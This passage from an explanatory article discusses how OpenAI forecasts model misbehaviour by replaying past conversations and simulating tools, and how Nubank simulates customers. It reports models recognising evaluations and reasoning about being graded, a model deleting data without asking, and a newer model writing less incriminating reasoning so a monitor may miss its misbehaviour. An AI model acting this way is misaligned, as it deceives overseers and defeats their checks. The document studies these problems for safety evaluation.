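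Like any random sample, the replayed conversations will usually miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and still uses hard prompts and deliberate attacks to look for rare but severe failures.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people hold different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Writing 5.4→5.2 for GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, the total error is

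forecast / realised = (rate in 5.4→5.2 / rate in 5.4→5.4) × (rate in 5.4→5.4 / realised rate).

In the first ratio, the model and the test environment are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same period and the same model, so a gap suggests that the environment is the cause.

Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 8, and the realised rate is 20. The change in conversations made the forecast too high by a factor of 1.25, and the environment made it too low by a factor of 2.5. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast at half the realised rate. A forecast can therefore look accurate despite containing both errors.

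The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed the software they use. Calculator hacking also requires a working browser tool, which is hard to simulate, and this may have contributed to the error.

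This is good evidence that unfaithful testing can distort forecasts more than a few months of changing conversations. Distribution shift could still matter, because the GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, the GPT-5.4 sample began on 12 March, and the two models did similar things for similar users. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. An error of a factor of 2.5 is also large compared with most of the changes the forecasts were meant to detect, such as the rise in hate by a factor of 2.2.

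The division also measures only how the changed conversations affected the rate of each listed misbehaviour. The conversations could have changed in many other ways that didn't affect those rates, or whose effects cancelled out.

For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI had updated system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so changes in users' requests may not be the cause. Still, Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations.

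A larger shift made the forecasts worse. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, whose users had talked to much older models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could use WildChat to compare models roughly, but not to detect a 1.5-fold change. Auditors also usually cannot see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar misconduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

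### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than exam questions or invented scenarios do.

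Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it to identify which came from tests. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious clues such as a request for a file called solution.py. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Some of the real conversations came from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

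A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so a second monitor looked for reasoning about how the model would be graded or supervised, which the researchers call metagaming. It found metagaming in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the records from alignment evaluations. The rates in simulated conversations were within 2.6 times the real ones on every measure. The simulation therefore largely avoids metagaming in ordinary chat, at least as far as the models' written reasoning shows.

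The problem returned in a later simulation of programming work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, measured across a mix of models.

Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, and Sol received 73. The difference is too large to be chance, and the relative difference grew slightly when OpenAI removed cases in which either model mentioned being evaluated. But the grader relied on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Some of the drop in flags may therefore be due to misbehaviour that the grader did not detect.

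### Simulating tools

Programming agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model simulate what each tool would have returned.

Williams and colleagues tested this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given Codex, the company's programming agent. They showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. With a basic tool simulator, it picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original continuation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close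 to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The researchers had improved this judge's instructions and revised the simulator's over eight rounds to fool it, so a different judge might notice more. In the later simulation with Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated continuation 42.6% of the time. The original continuation also helps less when the new model takes a different approach from the old one, which is when the forecast matters most.

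A realistic simulation can also include features of real work that make a model suspect it is being tested. A reply to a forum post about the study, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, mentions tool errors and files that change unexpectedly. Removing these features would make the simulation less realistic.

### What the rates count

The realised rate also depends on the grader's accuracy. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so a mistake it made consistently would affect both rates, and the forecast could look accurate even if both were wrong. Grading errors matter particularly when misbehaviour is rare. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add 10 cases per 100,000, almost as many as the 11.4 it recorded for GPT-5.4's help with non-violent wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues used graders that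 OpenAI had already validated, but did not correct the rates for the graders' errors.

Grading is also harder to keep consistent in practice than in a study. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared the simulated rates with rates from a simulation of GPT-5.5 instead of rates from real use. If the environment distorts both simulations equally, the distortion cancels. In a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations, the typical error due to the environment had fallen to a factor of 1.2.

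The study measures misbehaviour rather than factual accuracy. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. A new model could therefore make many more errors about history, such as giving wrong dates for treaties, without any of the 20 rates changing, if its reasoning did not show that they were wrong. The categories also leave out flattery, the fault in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, although two of them cover encouraging delusions and emotional dependence. OpenAI writes that the method could forecast any property of a model's replies, but this would require a grader that can recognise that property.

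According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company used the forecasts mainly to look for large increases in the most worrying categories, and would have investigated further if it had found any. The forecasts do not account for the separate filters that block some harmful replies, so users should see fewer harmful replies than forecast.

### Invented customers at Nubank

Replaying old conversations cannot show how a user would react to the new model's reply. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, simulates the customers as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model plays customers with various problems and writing styles. Nubank's support agent answers them over several turns, and the simulator generates made-up results when the agent calls a tool, for example to look up a delivery.

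To test the simulator, they compared 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each of four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. A language model marked each conversation on five yes-or-no checks. The table shows the average share of checks failed. The last column is for a simpler simulator without the main one's detailed planning of each customer's situation.

| Version | Real customers | Nubank's simulator | Simpler simulator |
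|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Nubank's simulator ranked the best and worst of the four versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Its scores correlated with the real ones at 0.74, compared with −0.09 for the simpler simulator. With only four versions, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.74 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The simulated customers typically wrote 111 words per conversation, whereas real ones wrote 19.

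Nubank needs a less accurate simulation than OpenAI does because it uses the simulation only to decide which versions to try with real customers. It tested 29 configurations based on freely available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The simulation also showed that Qwen failed to retrieve the necessary information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. The engineers reduced these failures by revising the prompt.

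In the live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points (95% interval 8.0 to 9.7). Customer satisfaction did not clearly change. An earlier trial compared a card delivery agent to its replacement, which was developed with the simulator. With the new agent, the share who finished without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the satisfaction score, which runs from −100 to 100, rose by 37 points.

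The chosen agents did well by these measures in the trials, but the trials don't show how much the simulation contributed, because the new agent also handled a wider range of requests than the old one. A customer who doesn't ask for a human may have given up rather than been helped. Alcobaça and colleagues report no live results for the configurations they rejected, so the simulation could have led them to reject a better one without knowing it, just as a lender never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.
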